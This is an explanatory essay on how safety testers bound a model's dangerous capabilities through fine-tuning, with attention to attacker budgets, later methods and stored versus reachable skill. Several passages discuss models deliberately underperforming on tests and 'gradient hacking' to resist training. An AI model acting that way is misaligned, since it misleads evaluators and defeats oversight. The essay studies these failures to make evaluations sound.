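Suppose a team's best fine-tuned model scores $x$ on a test of some dangerous skill. The team wants to conclude that nobody will get more than $x + m$, where $m$ is a safety margin. The argument could go like this:

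1. The testers' best fine-tuned version of the model scored $x$.
2. No adversary who can get hold of the model has more skill, better data or more computing power than the testers had.
3. The training called for the best performance the model could give. Its demonstrations were good enough, or its reinforcement learning tried the strategies that work.
4. The training tasks were enough like the test tasks that whatever held the model back on the test also appeared in training, which could then correct it.
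5. A model that fails the test would also fail at the real dangerous task.
6. During the period in question, new methods will add no more than $m$ to the score.

Therefore, nobody will get the model to score above $x + m$ during that period, or use it to do the harm that a higher score would indicate.

Few testers could fully defend every premise, so in practice the margin also has to cover what their own training missed. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish assumptions of this kind and justify them to outside experts. Their three assumptions for an existing model are that the developer has considered every route to harm, that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that the testers brought out enough of the model's ability. They add that a developer who can't justify these assumptions shouldn't use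 the test results to argue that a model is safe.

*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (Carlsmith, 2023) proposes a principle that would support much of the argument. It holds that, with rare exceptions, existing training techniques can get a model to do a task it is capable of, provided that people can check whether it has done the task and the model is not wildly superhuman. Carlsmith borrows an example in which a blue banana appears on a computer's screen only if someone has hacked the machine. Testers can see whether the banana appears even if they don't know how to hack the machine themselves.

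The hypothesis implies that if existing techniques can't get a model to do a checkable task, the model probably can't do it. But a team with a limited budget may not use those techniques well. The hypothesis also covers only what a model can already do, not what it could learn from further training.

### Two things to bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Joshua Clymer, Redwood Research, January 2025) distinguishes two kinds of bound. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model by fine-tuning it, prompting it or building software around it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates the worst the model itself might do in deployment if something there triggers dangerous behaviour that didn't appear in the tests.

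In both cases, the testers study a substitute for something they can't study. They use a team of experts in place of the human adversary, and a version of the model that behaves as badly as the developer can plausibly imagine in place of the deployed model. The bound holds if the substitute is at least as dangerous as the original.

Bounding what a model might do on its own takes more effort than bounding what criminals could do with it. Testers who stand in for criminals only have to do better than the criminals, so an ability that no human could bring out doesn't matter. But a model acting on its own might use that ability, so testers must get close to the model's real limit. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for human misuse, but they find it unclear how anyone could currently do so for a model acting autonomously.

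### Comparing testers with attackers

Clymer considers the bound on human adversaries fairly simple to assess as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because it only requires comparing labour and skill. He imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model and are probably each more skilled. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, applies the same standard. It says limited elicitation may be enough if the attackers are unsophisticated, but more sophisticated attackers require a more thorough effort.

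The comparison has to cover skill, data and computing power separately, because plenty of one doesn't always make up for a lack of another. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, but its training data was patchy. Someone with much less money and one excellent dataset might have done better.

Small budgets can also buy a lot. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, started from a finished open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, which solved 58% of 36 held-out hacking puzzles in a single attempt. The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students. With eight hours of computing on an H100 processor, at a cost of less than $36, they raised the score by more than 40% of its original value, to above

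$$0.58 \times 1.4 \approx 81\%$$

The experiments used no stronger model and no outside expertise. However, the largest gains came when the model could start again after a failure, which an attacker often can't do against a live system. Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts also helped, but on this budget, repeated attempts and revised prompts helped more.

An evaluator who spends heavily on fine-tuning could therefore still get a lower score than an attacker who spends $36, if the evaluator gives the fine-tuned model only one attempt at each task. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts, and the number of steps in each, until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has stopped.

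Testers are in the strongest position when they can do things that attackers can't. For example, a developer can fine-tune a model or test a helpful-only version, while the public has only a monitored interface. Barnett and Thiergart point out that once someone steals or publishes the weights, attackers can do essentially the same things as the testers. They add that states keep their best capabilities secret, so a developer can hardly judge whether its team is better than a state's.

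### Why the bound weakens after release

A team's fine-tuning may match what attackers can do today but not what they can do next year. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat its tests as methods improve, so each upper bound has to hold only until the next test. If the results get worse, the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

A company that has published the weights can repeat the tests too, but it can't do much about a bad result, so its original bound has to hold for as long as people would still want to use the model for harm. Clymer doubts that a developer could build a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, whose published work gradually makes every open model easier to improve.

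A red team and an attacker working at the same time are roughly level because both can read the same publications. But anyone who kept a copy of a model's weights can use a method published in 2026, which the team that tested the model in 2025 couldn't. Eventually, the best argument for relying on an old bound may be that better open models exist, so nobody would gain much from improving the old one, but that argument doesn't address the risk from the newer models.

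### When training misses the model's best

Even a testing team that is well matched to the likely attackers may train a model badly, and a less skilled attacker may stumble on a method that works better. When testers want an upper bound on what the model itself might do, they have no human attackers to compare themselves with, so the bound depends even more on how well they trained the model.

Training a model to imitate demonstrations doesn't reward it for doing better than the people or models that produced them, even if it could. Experts can make up for some of this by taking their time. Clymer notes that a person can spend a week preparing an action that an AI agent would produce in five minutes. But the way a person does a task well may not suit a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training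 a model to imitate those experts might make it check less often and perform worse.

Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models also fell short in this way, because training on reference critiques of code left a model well below a level it could certainly reach. An equally skilled attacker could have gone further by using different demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to check the result. But it can't reward a strategy the model never tries, and a rare strategy may not turn up in the testers' run. An attacker who can make many more attempts may find it using the same method on the same weights. Testers can improve their chances of finding it by suggesting strategies for the model to try, but they can only suggest ones they think of.

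Training may also miss a weakness because it includes too few tasks like the tested one. In one of Clymer's examples, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on just one task, that task has an even chance of being in the test half, where training can't correct the problem directly. If a weakness affects a share $f$ of all tasks, the chance that it affects none of $n$ training tasks is $(1-f)^n$. If it affects 10% of tasks, the chance is 59% with five training tasks and about 0.5% with fifty.

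Fifty good tasks may be hard to get, since writing a dangerous task and a correct solution takes experts' time. Training on the tested tasks would solve the coverage problem, but the model could then learn the answers, as models did with tic-tac-toe in Taylor and colleagues' contest. The training tasks therefore have to be similar enough to the test to correct the model's weaknesses, but not so similar that they reveal the answers.

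Fine-tuning can leave a weakness in place even when the training tasks cover it. If the model falls short on one task in 200, correcting this barely changes the average loss, so training may not correct it. The shortfall has little effect on an average score, but it matters a great deal if success at that one task would be dangerous.

A model might also underperform on purpose, but Clymer argues that training is likely to remove this behaviour if it lowers the model's reward on the training tasks and the test tasks are similar to them.

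### When the test is unlike the danger

Testers use proxy tasks instead of having a model carry out a real attack. Barnett and Thiergart explain that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy to do the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, a low score does little to bound the model's ability to do it. For example, a model that can't write a complex program from scratch might still be able to adapt an existing one.

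Whether the model needs a skill also depends on who is using it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. A novice might be stuck without help finding them, but an experienced biologist could find them without the model. The score might therefore bound the harm a novice could do with the model but provide little evidence about the harm an expert could do.

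For an upper bound, an easy proxy is more useful than a hard one. Suppose an attack requires a model to read a technical diagram. If the model can't read even a simple diagram after serious training, it is unlikely to manage the attack. Failing a full simulation of the attack is weaker evidence, because the model may have been missing only one small step, which a person could supply.

Narrow failures are also a problem because, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, a model can learn from material in its prompt, so one that barely fails every part of a task might pass them all if given the right documents. A score close to the danger level therefore needs a wider margin, or a further test of the model with those documents in its prompt.

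### How much later methods add

To choose a margin, a developer needs some idea of how much new methods improve finished models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods that people had applied to language models after pretraining, such as fine-tuning them to use tools, prompting them to reason step by step, and choosing the best of many answers. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

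$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used to train the original model, and $C'$ is the compute it would have taken to reach the improved score without the new method. A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as training with five times the compute.

Most of the methods studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million or so, 0.01% would be about $5,000.

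These figures are now dated. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. They often measured a method's gain against a model that had received no comparable help. For example, fine-tuning a model on coding puzzles that it had written and solved itself produced a gain of more than 22, but the baseline was a model with no fine-tuning for coding. A testing team that already uses the best available methods should expect later ones to add less.

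Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from a newer method, training a model to reason at length before it answers. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across several models and three tests of mathematics and science, the equivalent compute multiplier ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Roughly half of the improvement seems to have come from the training and half from the extra thinking time. If the two effects multiply, each is worth a factor of about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3$.

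Epoch AI describes these estimates as highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. The gain also varies with the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, and Epoch AI expects the largest gains where answers are easy to check. That makes cybersecurity a worrying case, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

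Developers now routinely train their leading models to reason, so those models already have this gain and won't get it again. But the gain shows how wrong an earlier bound could have been. Someone estimating the worst case for GPT-4o in mid-2024 would have needed to add a margin for a method that OpenAI had not yet released.

Scaffolds have also had large effects. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), in late 2024 the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised average success on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold. The difference has since narrowed. The institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or people haven't had time to build good scaffolds for the newest models.

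A developer can turn such gains into a margin if it knows how scores rise with pretraining compute. Suppose that a fine-tuned model scores 40% on some test, that the danger level is 60%, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. A method with a gain of 10 would bring the model to 55%, and one with a gain of 5 would bring it to

$$40 + 15 \times \log_{10} 5 \approx 50\%$$

Either method alone leaves the model below the danger level. If the two gains multiply, they bring it to about 65%. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers often combine methods successfully, but they didn't know how large the combined gain could become. The margin therefore depends on how many methods will appear while people still use the model and how much each one adds. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures take effect below the level currently thought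 dangerous.

### What is stored and what is reachable

The errors discussed so far all make the estimate too low, but a large training run can make it too high, because it may teach the model the skill that the testers wanted to measure. Davidson and colleagues describe how researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a Google language model, on 118 gigabytes of mathematical and scientific text, using about 10% as much compute as pretraining. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version then did better on the hardest tests than the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

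This result shows how good at mathematics someone could make the small model, but not that its weights already held that ability, since the model could have learned a great deal from 118 gigabytes of text. If the subject had been dangerous, the score would have overstated the model's latent capability, but it would have been the right one for estimating what an attacker with the same texts and computing power could achieve.

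Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that inferring a capability from a score requires first assuming a theory of what it means to be capable. For fine-tuning, at least two theories are possible. A capability may be something the weights already support, or something a particular person could build from them with a particular budget.

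An invented case with three models shows how much the two can differ. The danger level is again a score of 60%. The second column gives the score that the weights already support, which nobody could measure directly in reality. The other columns give the best score each of two attackers could reach, one with fifty examples and the other with a large technical dataset and plenty of computing power.

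| Model | Stored in the weights | Reachable with fifty examples | Reachable with a large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| C | 75% | 25% | 45% |

A worst-case test with the large dataset gives A and B the same score, although A already had the skill and B had to learn it. For a company that expects only attackers with few resources, only A is dangerous. If well-funded attackers could get the weights, both are dangerous, and it matters little that B had little of the skill before fine-tuning.

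Model C has the most stored ability, but neither attacker can bring it out. This can happen in practice. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability in one of Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models, even though the model still did almost as well as ever when given the password. C is below the danger level for both attackers, at least until someone finds a better method.

The two kinds of bound should therefore go in separate columns. The risk of a human adversary misusing a model depends on what that adversary can access, while the risk from the model's own actions depends mainly on what its weights already support. C could therefore pose the greatest risk of the second kind, although it scores lowest of the three after training on the large dataset. B's score of 70% would greatly overstate the danger from the original B, which never received the training.

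A high score from a large fine-tuning run is a safe overestimate if the only aim is to avoid missing a danger. But a company that uses it for every decision may hold back a harmless model. The score can even overestimate what attackers could achieve, if the testers used private data that no attacker could get.

### How far to trust a fine-tuning test

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger (2023) is more optimistic about testing a model after fine-tuning it on examples of the task. He imagines a developer who collects multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, divides them at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. Because the two parts come from the same source, the model can't easily do well in training and badly on the test.

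Hubinger thinks a fine-tuning test is trustworthy unless the model can engage in "gradient hacking", which means thinking in ways that stop training from changing it as intended. A model would need detailed knowledge of how training affects its own workings to do this, so he expects these tests to remain reliable until models are well beyond human ability.

He has less confidence in reinforcement learning, because a model could avoid trying the strategy that testers want to reward. For tasks that people can check but can't demonstrate well, he suggests training on weak demonstrations first and then using reinforcement learning to find better ones. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre answers often helped reinforcement learning recover hidden abilities in Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models.

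Clymer doubts that gradient hacking is the main way fine-tuning fails, and worries about "more boring failures". The best strategy for a model may be one that no human would demonstrate. Training may need more examples than a developer can afford. Future models might also learn on the job by updating an internal memory over weeks, an ability developers might be unable to train directly because existing training methods work poorly over such long periods. This last possibility is speculative, but the first two could affect existing models.

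He also gives an argument in Hubinger's favour. Suppose a model does a task well in real use but badly in a test. If the two situations differ only in a few cues, a small number of examples might be enough to make the model behave in the test as it does in real use. This fits the finding that a few bits of information can unlock a stored ability. But the argument assumes the model already shows the ability in some setting, so it helps less with abilities that have never appeared.

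The evidence so far favours Clymer's doubts about the premise. The locked model that learned too little from reference critiques wasn't resisting its training, and neither, as far as anyone knows, was gpt-oss when it stayed below the experts on laboratory protocols. Fine-tuning can therefore fail to bring out a model's full capability even if current models can't resist it on purpose, and Hubinger may well be right that they can't.

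Hubinger also defines a capability test as one that measures whether a model could do a task if it tried, meaning what it can already do. Yet he describes the biology example as a test of whether the model can *learn* the necessary knowledge from training on the task. Even if the test worked perfectly, it would measure only what the model could learn from that set of questions. A low score would be some reassurance about an attacker with similar questions, but not about one with a better dataset.
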